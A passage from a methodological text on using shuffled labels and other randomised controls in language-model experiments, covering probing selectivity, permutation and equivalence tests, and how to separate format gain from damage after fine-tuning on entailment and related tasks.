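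The networks did this without special settings, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a network reproduced 95.20% of about a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels increased.

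These results are still part of the debate about why large networks generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses them to argue against the explanation that such networks are effectively simple despite their many parameters, because a simple model would have failed to fit the random labels.

Low-rank adapters also have ample capacity to memorise training items, and Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on the same items 12 times. A control model trained this way on permuted labels could plausibly get most of its training items right. On a large, balanced training set, no general rule about the sentences is likely to do much better than 50% on permuted labels, so nearly all training accuracy above that comes from memorising particular items.

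Experimenters should therefore report the control model's scores on both the shuffled training items and the held-out ones. Suppose the model scores 95% on the training items and 50% on the held-out ones. The high training score shows that the model could memorise the items and that the training worked. If both scores were 50%, the training might have been too short or the learning rate too low.

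### Control tasks and selectivity

A control model can score above chance on held-out data if the random labels follow a consistent rule. Hewitt and Liang (2019) built such a rule in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to study probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's representations. A probe may identify nouns and verbs accurately because the representations contain this information, or because the probe itself has learned each word's tag.

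Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and uses it wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be a verb and "run" always an adjective. A probe that memorises these tags can apply them to new sentences containing the same words. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that appeared in training, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

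Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, and got the following results for part-of-speech tagging.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

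All three probes identify real parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is much better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo's representations contain. Hewitt and Liang recommended choosing probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control.

Selectivity would have been much less useful with an ordinary label permutation in both sets. The control score would always have been close to chance, so subtracting it would have added no information to the real score. In Gawin's experiment, selectivity for fine-tuned BERT would be about 57 points, which is just its 90% score minus the one-third expected by chance.

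### What selectivity measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to using selectivity to choose probes. They pointed out that the ideal program for a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 15% of those, the table will be right on about 96% of the test words (1 − 0.05 × 0.85). Selecting for low control accuracy therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people also have to memorise words when they learn a language.

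Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representations encode linguistic structure, or only that the probe learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues' deeper objection was that this is a false dichotomy. If the aim is to measure how much information the representations contain about a label, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, because a weaker probe misses some of that information.

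Both sides have a point, because they measure different things. A powerful probe is better for finding out whether information is present at all, while selectivity is more useful for judging how much the probe itself contributed to the result. Pimentel and colleagues agreed that the second question was reasonable but thought researchers had yet to define it properly.

The control score may depend on the representations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a language model itself as the probe, and got 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below the real task. This gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representations can help with the control task even though its labels are random. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this, since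 their linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, probably because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

Researchers have proposed two alternatives. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, and reports that the method doesn't need to be tuned for selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues instead compare the information in the full representation with what remains after they remove part of it. For parts of speech, they removed the context and kept only the word. BERT beat one such word-only baseline in just five of eleven languages, which suggests that most of the information came from the word itself.

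The same comparison works well for entailment. The experimenter would measure how well a model predicts the label from the hypothesis alone, and then how much adding the premise improves the prediction. This addresses the problem of one-sided cues without the experimenter having to decide how much memorising a model should be allowed to do.

Control tasks are harder to adapt to entailment. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used one for part-of-speech tagging but judged that control tasks don't apply to whole sentences, because they assign labels to words. For news topics, they compared their probes with probes trained on representations from an untrained network. A compromise may be possible for entailment pairs, since the same predicates appear in many items. An experimenter could randomly assign a label to each hypothesis predicate,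 such as "true" for every item with "died in" and "false" for every item with "was born in". A model's score on new items would then show how easily it memorises a label for each predicate.

### Shuffling within groups

An experimenter can also preserve a suspected cue and shuffle everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of models that reason step by step. They copied internal states from the written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. Some of these states led to the correct answer, and the researchers trained a probe to predict which ones would.

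States from early in the reasoning tend to work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Each position kept its success rate, but the labels no longer depended on anything else about the state.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen working state above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 25 tasks with LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836 and the shuffled ones 0.552, a difference (called selectivity) of 0.284. The success rate at each position therefore explains only a small part of the result. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the averages were 0.796 and 0.532.

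Mehrafarin and Konstas also ran a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which all the states at one position shared a random label. The LLaMA probes scored 0.615 on it, so they could distinguish positions to some extent. On the Causal Judgement task, the Qwen probe scored slightly worse with real labels than with the random ones. Permuting the labels without grouping them by position would have completely hidden the role of position.

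For entailment, the experimenter could shuffle labels among items with the same hypothesis predicate. In the "went to" example, the 160 "true" and 40 "false" labels would be shuffled within that group of 200, and the other labels within the remaining 800. The rule based on the predicate would still score 62%. Someone who understood every sentence would score about 54.5%, because their answers would match the labels only by chance within each group. Unlike re-pairing, this method keeps the original sentence pairs, so it can't create odd combinations of topics. But it needs several items for each predicate, with both labels among them.

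By contrast, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used an ordinary label shuffle. They trained probes to recognise whether a set of documents was sufficient to answer a question, insufficient, or contradictory. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 language models. With randomly shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332 across the 13 models tested this way. Huq and colleagues took the difference as a sign that the probes depended on meaningful labels and weren't just separating arbitrary classes.

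With three equally common classes, a score of about one third was to be expected anyway. A more convincing baseline is their classifier trained on the words in the questions and documents, without a language model's internal states. It scored only 0.356 with the real labels, but could have scored much higher if individual words had given the answers away.

### Measuring chance

The first score to report is the one from always giving the most common answer. On the 70/30 test this is 70%, so a model that scores 68% does no better than this trivial rule, even though 68% is well above 50%.

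Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by calculating accuracy separately for each label and averaging the results. A model that always answers "false" gets 100% on the false items and 0% on the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. With shuffled test labels and two possible answers, the expected balanced accuracy is 50% however often the model gives each answer, as long as every reply is readable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found a gap of up to 0.55 between balanced and ordinary accuracy on a bracket-counting task in which some labels were very rare.

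A score also needs a confidence interval. For a test with n independent items and an expected accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. On a balanced test of 200 items, that is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.069,

or about seven percentage points. A control score anywhere from 43% to 57% would be unremarkable. The margin falls to about three points with 1,000 items and 2.3 points with the 1,784 items in the directional Levy/Holt test. For Gawin's 1,080 pairs and three classes, it is about 2.8 points.

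These intervals are too narrow if the items are related. A pair and its reverse use the same predicates, so a model that has learned one predicate wrongly may get several items wrong. One solution is the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many new test sets drawn with replacement from the original, provided that each draw takes a whole group of related items.

Huq and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap samples for their main results, but kept the trained probes' answers fixed. Such intervals show how much the score depends on the choice of test items, but not how much it would change if the researchers retrained the probes.

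#### Permutation tests

The experimenter can also use shuffling to test whether the original model's score is higher than chance would explain. This doesn't require any more training. The model's answers stay fixed while a program permutes the correct labels m times and counts the number of permutations, b, in which the accuracy is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

(b + 1) / (m + 1).

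The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real arrangement of labels, which would be as likely as any other if the answers and labels were unrelated. They also prevent a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. If 12 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used a permutation test to find out whether their probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type. For LLaMA, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Each task appeared in many of these comparisons, so the comparisons were not independent. The researchers therefore shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks. None of 100,000 shuffles gave as large a difference, so p was 1/100,001, just under 0.00001.

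A small p-value shows only that the answers and labels are related. A model that uses only the "went to" rule can easily pass this test. Permuting labels within each hypothesis predicate is stricter because the shuffled scores then include whatever the model gains from the predicate alone.

Some experimenters want to include the effects of training, so they fine-tune a new control model for every shuffle. The same formula applies, but the compute required limits how many shuffles they can run. With five shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

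Even when a formal test is impractical, a single control run isn't enough, because the result depends on the particular shuffle and on the training seed, which determines details such as the order of the training items. Suppose five control models, each with a new shuffle of the training and test labels, score 56%, 47%, 52%, 49% and 51% on 200 items. The first result alone might look like a small leak, but the average is 51%, with a margin of about three points. If all five runs used the same test labels, the average would be less reliable, because an unusual set of labels could shift every score in the same direction.

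#### Showing that a score is at chance

A control whose score is not significantly above chance may still have a true accuracy above chance, though researchers often write that it "fell to chance". If the test is small enough, almost any control will appear to be at chance by this standard. For example, a score of 54% on 200 balanced items has a 95% interval from about 47% to 61%, which is compatible with guessing but also with a true accuracy of 60%, which would indicate a substantial cue.

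To show that a score really is close to chance, the experimenter first has to decide how close is close enough. Suppose the limit is five points either way. An equivalence test then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

With 200 items, the 90% interval extends almost six points each way, so even a score of exactly 50% would fail. With 1,784 items, it extends about two points each way, so a score of 51% would pass comfortably. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the experimenter needs about 1,100 items for a 90% probability of passing.

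This matters most for re-pairing and for shuffles within groups, where a cue could keep the score above chance. If the experimenter permutes the labels freely in both sets, the expected score is already known, so a large deviation from it is a reason to check the code.

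## Training on shuffled relations and testing on true ones

If an experimenter shuffles only the training data, the control model can get any score on the test. Every model scores at chance when the test labels are shuffled, but the correct answers on an intact test still depend on the sentences. The control model's score therefore reflects what it learned from training apart from the relation, and researchers can use it to measure the format gain.

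### Three models, one test

The comparison needs the base model, a copy tuned on true relations, and a control tuned the same way on shuffled ones. All three answer the same test questions, which use true relations. Suppose that on a balanced test of 1,000 questions, the base model scores 62% and the model tuned on true relations scores 80%. The table splits this 18-point improvement for three possible control scores.

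| Control model | Control minus base | True-tuned minus control |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 14 points | 4 points |
| 61% | −1 point | 19 points |
| 50% | −12 points | 30 points |

If the control model scores 76%, most of the improvement is format gain, because training on shuffled relations worked nearly as well as training on true ones. If it scores 61%, which is one point below the base model and well within the noise, repeated exposure to the template apparently didn't help, so the improvement depends on true relations. If it scores 50%, the control model has lost ability that the base model had, and the improvement can't be split into format gain and gain from true relations, because true relations would account for 30 points of an 18-point improvement.

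A little algebra shows what each result can establish. Let B, T and C be the accuracies of the base, true-tuned and control models. Suppose either kind of training adds a format gain F, true relations add a further gain R, and shuffled relations do damage D. Then

T = B + F + R

C = B + F − D.

Therefore, F = (C − B) + D and R = (T − C) − D. Since the damage D can't be negative, the format gain is at least C − B, and the true relations contributed at most T − C. These equations are a simplification, because a model that gives more readable answers also has more opportunities to use what it has learned.

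A control score of 76% therefore means a format gain of at least 14 points. A score of 61% could mean no format gain and one point of damage, or a format gain of 10 points and 11 points of damage. In the second case, the true relations contributed only 8 points. A score of 50% is compatible with any format gain from 0 to 18 points.

If the shuffle keeps each label with its hypothesis, C − B will also include the effect of any cues in the hypotheses, so an experimenter who wants to measure format gain alone should permute the labels.

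### Why shuffled training does damage

Permuted labels contain no information about entailment, but training on them changes the model. The training loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labeled answer. Suppose a base model gives 90% probability to one answer and 10% to the other. On balanced, permuted data, the label matches the more probable answer about half the time. The loss is 0.11 when they match and 2.30 when they don't, for an average of 1.20. A model that gives each answer 50% has a lower loss, 0.69.

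Training therefore pushes the model towards favouring no label over the others, and it pushes hardest against the model's most confident answers. If the base model can already recognise entailment to some degree, many of those answers were right before training.

Lower confidence doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, since a model that assigns the right answer 51% probability still chooses it. But the model can reduce the loss much below 0.69 only by memorising the labels of individual items. What it memorises about "died in" or "was born in" can then affect its answers to new questions with the same predicates, and override its remaining slight preference for the right answer. More passes through the data give this more time to happen.

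### Shuffled entailment graphs

Cheng and colleagues applied this design to entailment itself. They shuffled the predicates in their training pairs but kept the prompt template. One shuffled item pairs the premise that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London with the hypothesis that he was born there. They fine-tuned four models on the shuffled pairs and tested them on real questions from directional Levy/Holt and from SNLI, a large dataset of everyday sentences that mostly contain no names. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, in per cent.

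| Model | Levy/Holt: base | true-tuned | control | SNLI: base | true-tuned | control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 69.25 | 71.49 | 52.00 | 85.06 | 85.80 | 51.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.78 | 72.82 | 52.77 | 85.47 | 85.64 | 50.34 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 66.87 | 73.69 | 51.03 | 87.49 | 86.62 | 49.07 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 77.40 | 77.46 | 56.25 | 90.01 | 89.85 | 52.91 |

Cheng and colleagues described the control scores as almost random and concluded that the models were "indeed learning textual entailment during fine-tuning". But every control model scored below its base model, by 16 to 21 points on Levy/Holt and 33 to 38 points on SNLI. All eight results resemble the 50% case in the invented experiment.

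A fall in the control model's score does not prove that the model trained on true relations learned entailment from the graphs. LLaMA-3-70B's control model fell by 21 points on Levy/Holt, even though training on true relations raised the model's score by only 0.06 points. On SNLI, training on true relations improved no model by more than 0.74 points and made both LLaMA models slightly worse.

The training data made damage likely. Cheng and colleagues had created their negative items by replacing predicates with others that take the same types of arguments. Shuffling mismatches the predicates in the positive items too. If those items kept the label "true", as the researchers' description suggests, the positive and negative items were all mismatched pairs, and the model could not use the relation between the sentences to tell them apart. The replies also state the judgement in words, so the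 control models would have been trained, over 12 passes through the data, to write that an assassination entails a birth.

The Levy/Holt score is the area under a precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the model ranks the questions from most to least likely to be entailments. Suppose a model answers "false" to everything, but is 60% sure when the premise entails the hypothesis and 95% sure when it doesn't. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, but its ranking is perfect, so the area is 100%. The control models' low areas on Levy/Holt therefore mean that their rankings had become nearly useless, which a habit of giving one answer can't explain.

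On SNLI, it is less clear that the control models were at chance. The expected area for random answers equals the share of positive items. SNLI has three labels in roughly equal numbers, and Cheng and colleagues merged two of them into "not entailed". Unless they also rebalanced the test, which they don't mention, random answers would score about 33%. The control models' scores of 49% to 53% would then mean the models had kept some of their ability.

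The experiment rules out the claim that training on this template improves a model whatever relations fill it. It can't show how much of LLaMA-3-8B's 6.8-point improvement on Levy/Holt came from learning the format. That part was probably small, because the base models already followed the format and a general bias towards one answer doesn't affect the score.

### Separating format gain from damage

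The most direct solution is to add a fourth model, trained on the format with data that don't contradict what the base model has already learned. For example, the experimenter can collect the base model's judgements on the training questions, right or wrong, rewrite them in the required format and fine-tune a copy of the model on them. This trains the copy to answer in the format without teaching it new relations or penalising it for identifying the ones it already can.

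Suppose this format-only model scores 74% in the invented experiment, while the control model scores 50%. The format gain is then 74 − 62 = 12 points, the damage is 74 − 50 = 24 points, and the true relations contributed the remaining 6 points. Without the format-only model, the control model's score was compatible with almost any explanation.

Another way to teach only the form is to hide the content. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, did this for arithmetic by masking the numbers in questions and worked solutions while keeping the wording and structure. They compared checkpoints from one language model's pretraining. Training on full solutions became effective at earlier checkpoints than training on masked ones, which fits the idea that format training mainly helps a model use abilities it already has. They had no scores for individual runs and regard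 the comparison as qualitative. For entailment, the experimenter could exclude every word that reveals the label, such as "True", "Yes" and "entails", from the training loss.

Testing the control model throughout training also helps. Suppose its accuracy rises from 62% to 73% in the first 200 steps and then falls to 50%. The early rise is probably format gain and the later fall is probably damage, because a model can learn to start its reply with "(A)" or "(B)" much faster than it can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels. The format gain is then at least 11 points, provided the experimenter chooses the stopping point using separate development questions.

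The two tuned models should be compared at the same training loss as well as after the same number of steps. True relations follow a pattern, so a model may fit them quickly. To fit permuted labels, it has to memorise them one by one, which may change the weights more. After the same number of steps, both models have had the same amount of training on the template, but one may have fitted its data much better than the other.

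Finally, the experimenter can permute only some of the labels. In a balanced dataset, permuting a share s of them makes about s/2 wrong.

| Labels permuted | Labels wrong | Score if format explains most of the gain | Score if the gain needs true relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 79% | 76% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 78% | 69% |
| 100% | 50% | 76% | 61% |

These scores are invented. In a third possible pattern, the score stays near 78% until three quarters of the labels are permuted, then drops to 50% when all of them are. At three quarters, 37.5% of the labels would be wrong and the training signal would be weak, so a score that high would suggest that the model was relying mostly on ability from pretraining. The sudden drop at the end would then look like damage to that ability. Each point on the curve requires at least one more fine-tuning run.

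### Shuffled confidence targets

Researchers have used similar designs on tasks other than entailment. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state how confident it was in its answers to trivia questions. The experiment includes all three parts of the comparison.

For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model and converted the number of correct ones into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The control model trained on the same answers, with the targets shuffled across questions. Cacioli scored the models by AUROC, which here measures how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. On 1,000 new questions, the base model scored 0.554, the model trained on real targets 0.774 and the control model 0.501.

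This resembles the 61% case. The base model was barely better than guessing, so it had little ability that shuffled training could damage, and practice at writing confidence figures didn't help. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the real targets.

However, the experiment that Cacioli had registered in advance gave a score of 0.509, not 0.774. It used only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most frequent answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were close to 95% and the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. Cacioli then removed this filter and obtained 0.774 from a single training run. The paper gives the same control score, 0.501, for both versions, so it is unclear whether each had its own control model.

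Both tuned models finished with a training loss of about 0.11, which Cacioli took as evidence that they had memorised their targets equally well. But this loss is averaged over the whole reply, most of which was the same for both models. Suppose a reply has 12 tokens and only one depends on the confidence target. A model that can't tell which of two equally common targets is correct has a loss of 0.69 on that token, but this adds only 0.06 to the average. To match two models by training loss, an experimenter should calculate the loss on the tokens that carry the label.

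Cacioli also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was not part of the training data. Accuracy was 54.2% for the base model, 77.4% for the model with real targets and 56.1% for the control model. The control model's score is based on only 66 of its 498 replies, 37 of them correct, because the scoring program could not read the rest. If unreadable replies counted as wrong, the control model would score 7.4% and the model with real targets 73.1%.

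The control was supposed to keep the format the same while removing the information in the targets. On this exam, the control model lost the format as well, although all the base model's replies were readable. Cacioli acknowledges that this prevents a fully controlled comparison. Reports of control scores should therefore include the share of readable replies.

### Random content inside a mathematics template

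Mao and colleagues went further by removing both the content of the questions and the information in the training signal. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They decided each reward by a virtual coin toss, instead of using a program to reward correct answers as is normally done.

Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, 32 times in each condition and tested it on 200 real arithmetic word problems. The model scored 20.5% before training. In one condition, the prompt told the model to solve a maths problem, show its reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line, but random tokens replaced the problem. In another, the whole prompt was random.

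| | Random tokens in the maths template | Random tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Highest final score | 68.5% | 23.0% |
| Average final score | 17.5% | 20.4% |
| Runs that gained more than 10 points | 4 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Runs that ended at 5% or below | 8 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The average score fell, so the results don't show that the template alone can teach a model arithmetic, even though the best run gained 48 points without seeing any real problems or any information about which answers were correct. The conditions differed most clearly in how much scores changed. Half of the runs with the template moved by more than ten points, mostly downwards, while none of the runs without it did. The difference in gains, four against none, could be due to chance (p = 0.125). The random strings also differed slightly between conditions, since only the fully random prompts excluded digits and words such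 as "solve".

Permuted labels do damage by pushing every run towards indifference, while random rewards make each run drift at random. When a fair coin sets the rewards, every set of rewards is as likely as its exact opposite, which would push the model the other way, so the basic updates average out to zero. A single run with the maths template could have given any result from 0% to 68.5%.

Part of the improvement may have been a format gain. Some untrained models answered a question correctly and then wrote another question, and the scoring program sometimes scored a number from the extra text instead of the answer. When Mao and colleagues cut off one OLMo-3 checkpoint's replies after the first block of text, its score rose from 15.5% to 53%, so a model could gain that much just by learning when to stop.

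Learning to follow the requested layout is a less likely explanation. In a related condition that filled the template with unrelated exam questions, the best run reached 86.5%, but none of its correct answers appeared on the marked line. Format gain depends on the scoring program as well as the template, so experimenters should check how the program handles the base model's replies before attributing a gain to format or reasoning.

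This study doesn't test entailment either. A constant template still can't predict the label, but training on the template may change how well a model uses what it already knows about arithmetic or entailment.

### Shuffled pictures and a frozen language model

Xu and colleagues froze their language model so that training could not damage it. Their system connects an image encoder to the language model through a small network called a projector, and training changes only the projector. During training, the system answers questions such as whether a picture contains a crow. The test then asks about broader categories, such as birds, that were never correct answers in training. Shuffling the pictures does not affect the language model's knowledge that crows are birds.

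With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the system's macro F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no", was 78.4 with the original pictures, 79.8 after the within-category shuffle and 50.0 after the across-category shuffle, which might label pictures of kayaks as crows. A baseline that always gave the more common answer scored 39.2.

The across-category macro F1 of 50.0 is close to guessing, as Xu and colleagues also concluded. It is 11 points above a trivial baseline, but macro F1 is low for a model that always gives the same answer. In the test questions about mammals, for instance, "yes" is correct for 332 out of 481, so always answering "yes" gives a macro F1 of about 41, while tossing a coin gives about 48.

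Their test also differs from the three-model comparison in that the test labels appear to follow the shuffle. A system that learned to call kayaks crows has to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture of a kayak contains a bird. The score measures whether the system extends its new labels consistently, not whether it still gives true answers. The experiment has no premises or hypotheses, so it doesn't test textual entailment, although the relation between crows and birds resembles entailment between words.

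Xu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they swapped the labels of whole categories, such as birds and school supplies. The shuffled system scored 95.2 at identifying its training concepts in new pictures, compared with 93.8 for the unshuffled system, which shows that the shuffled system had trained properly. On the broader categories, the shuffled system scored 51.5 and the unshuffled system 57.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

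An entailment experiment could train only a few vectors added to the prompt and freeze the rest of the model. Training on shuffled relations would then leave the other weights unchanged, although the new vectors could still make the model answer badly.

### Earlier controls

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained prompt vectors of this kind, but they randomised the model instead of the data. They wanted to know how many facts, such as where Dante was born, BERT had learned in pretraining. They added trainable vectors to a sentence with a blank and adjusted them until BERT filled in the blank correctly for a set of training facts, then tested it on other facts about the same relation.

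This method recovered 50.8% of the test facts with the pretrained BERT. It still recovered 19.9% with a BERT whose parameters were all random, purely from regularities in the training data. For example, 72% of the answers for the relation between a place and its continent were "Antarctica", so a prompt that always produces that word will do well.

The random-network control can miss regularities that a pretrained model would find. An older method, which searches for prompts made of ordinary tokens, recovered nothing from the random network. But for six relations, its prompts made the pretrained BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Zhong and colleagues suggest that random networks are harder to optimise. This difficulty, like damage from shuffled training, lowers the control score and makes pretrained knowledge look more important than it is.

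They also divided the test facts into 10,546 "easy" ones, which at least one of three models without pretrained knowledge got right, and 23,493 "hard" ones. Their method recovered 75.6% of the easy facts and 33.0% of the hard ones. The same division would work poorly for true-or-false entailment questions, because a model that guesses gets half of them right, so many hard questions would count as easy.

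In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) studied instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks, each with a written description and some worked examples. They kept the pretrained model the same and changed the instructions, either giving the worked examples wrong answers or cutting the description to little more than the allowed answers. Models trained on either version still did about as well on new tasks as models trained on the original instructions.

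They also compared instruction tuning with random guessing among the allowed answers. With little training data, the tuned model gave exactly the right answer on classification tasks 43% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random guessing and about 30% for the original model. Knowing the allowed answers was therefore enough to match nearly all of the improvement. However, only the worked examples in the prompt were wrong, and the model was still trained to produce correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that models can ignore bad examples, but not that they can learn from shuffled labels.

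Later experiments randomised the training signal instead. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the relations, Cacioli permuted the targets, and Mao and colleagues assigned rewards by coin toss. These studies start from a pretrained model, which, unlike a randomly initialised one, already has abilities. They can therefore measure how training affects those abilities, but the training can also damage them.

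Suppose a randomly initialised copy of the model, fine-tuned on the true entailment relations, scores 58% in the invented experiment. The pretrained model tuned on the same relations beats chance by 30 points, and at least 8 of those points could then come from regularities in the training data that can be learned without pretraining. Tuning a pretrained model on permuted labels could not show this, because the permutation removes those regularities along with the relation.

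## Testing a correctly trained model on shuffled relations

An experimenter can train the model on true relations and shuffle only the test, which avoids damaging the model. The model's weights stay the same, so any change in its answers comes from the change in the questions. This version needs no second fine-tuning run and works on models that have not been fine-tuned for entailment.

Shuffling the relations makes it difficult to decide what counts as a right answer. If the premise changes from "Ana was assassinated in Lima" to "Ana gave a speech in Lima", it no longer entails that Ana died there, but the answer in the key is still "true".

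### Two scoring rules

Suppose an experimenter replaces the premise predicate in each of 1,000 balanced questions, and none of the new premises entails its hypothesis. Under the first rule, the experimenter keeps the original labels, so 500 questions count as "true" and 500 as "false". Under the second, the experimenter uses the correct labels for the new questions, which are all "false".

After shuffling, a model that judges every relation correctly will answer "false" every time. Those answers score 50% against the original labels and 100% against the new correct labels. The table compares it with three models that ignore the premise, including the earlier rule that answers "true" only when the hypothesis contains "went to".

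| How the model answers | Intact test | Shuffled test, original labels | Shuffled test, new truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every relation correctly | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| "True" only for "went to" | 62% | 62% | 80% |
| Always "false" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always "true" | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Scoring the shuffled items against their original labels measures how much of a model's advantage remains without the relation. The perfect model loses all of its advantage, while the "went to" rule loses none because it never used the premise. Scoring against the new truth measures how often a model predicts entailment where there is none. But a model that always answers "false" gets the same two shuffled scores as the perfect model, and only their scores on the intact test differ.

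Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model answers "true" to 400 of the 500 entailing questions and 150 of the 500 others, which gives it 75% on the intact test. After the shuffle, it answers "true" to 160 of the first group and 60 of the second. It scores 78% against the new correct answers, close to the original 75%, but the number of "true" answers fell from 550 to 220, so the premises clearly matter. Against the original labels it scores 60%, which means that something in the hypotheses or the names still predicts the label. Reporting the share of "true" answers for each original label, before and after the shuffle, lets readers work out both scores.

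The original-label score also depends on the share of "false" labels in the test. After the shuffle, a perfect model would answer "false" to every item, so it would score 78.7% on the full Levy/Holt dataset, where 78.7% of the labels are "false". On a test with 70% "true" labels, it would score 30%, which looks worse than chance. A model that always answers "false", whatever the input, would get the same scores.

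### Scores that really are below chance

A good model can score far below chance if the shuffle makes every label wrong. Every answer that was correct on the intact test now counts as wrong, so a model with accuracy a on that test can score at most 1 − a on the shuffled one.

Sakata and colleagues ran a test of this kind on hierarchies of concepts, such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They applied a linear map to a language model's hidden state for a concept like "Tokyo" to pick its parent from among the parents at the same level. They fitted the map on correct pairs. For the control, they gave every concept in the test set a wrong parent from the same domain and level. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.018. With the three other models, accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.81 on the correct pairs and between 0.007 and 0.016 on the wrong ones.

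This score is lower than random guessing would give. With ten candidate parents, for example, a guess would be right about 10% of the time, whichever parents the experimenter counted as correct. A map that picks the true parent 84% of the time would score only about 1.8% if a wrong parent were counted as correct, assuming its other answers were spread evenly over the nine wrong parents. The number of candidates varied between domains and levels, but the same reasoning applies. A score this low means the map was still picking the true parents and the answer key was wrong.

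Sakata and colleagues used the control to check that the map did more than distinguish lower-level concepts from higher-level ones. The original score of 0.84 had already shown this. All the candidates were at the same level, so a map that could only tell levels apart would have had to guess among them and could not have scored that high. The shuffled score was also largely predictable, since it could not have exceeded 0.16.

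If there are only two labels, making every label wrong swaps them, so a model that scores 84% on the intact test scores exactly 16% on the shuffled one.

### The random premise task

McKenna and colleagues introduced the Random Premise Task to test whether models answer entailment questions from memory. They replaced the predicates in the premises and scored answers against the correct labels for the new pairs, so every "entailment" answer counted as a false positive.

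The researchers tested three models from 2022 and early 2023: LLaMA (65 billion parameters), GPT-3.5, and PaLM (540 billion). They did not fine-tune the models, but put four worked examples with explanations before each question. The questions came from the directional Levy/Holt test. The models chose among entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the researchers merged the last two into "not entailed".

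To find out which hypotheses a model already treated as true, they showed it each one without a premise and asked whether it was true or false. They called a hypothesis attested if the model answered "true", then compared how often the model answered "entailment" for attested hypotheses and for the rest. These are the results for GPT-3.5.

| GPT-3.5's "entailment" answers | Hypothesis attested | Hypothesis not attested |
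|---|---|---|
| Original premises | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| Random premises | 41.3% | 18.8% |

The attested hypotheses might really follow from their premises more often, which would explain the difference in the first row without any bias. Random premises remove most of that connection, yet GPT-3.5 was still 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis was attested. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Those two models had received only pretraining, so McKenna and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from pretraining and not from later training on instructions or human feedback.

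However, both rates fell steeply when the premises became random, so GPT-3.5's answers depended on the premises as well as on the model's beliefs. Telling the model to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped, with rates of 39.0% and 17.6% for random premises.

### What a perfect model would score

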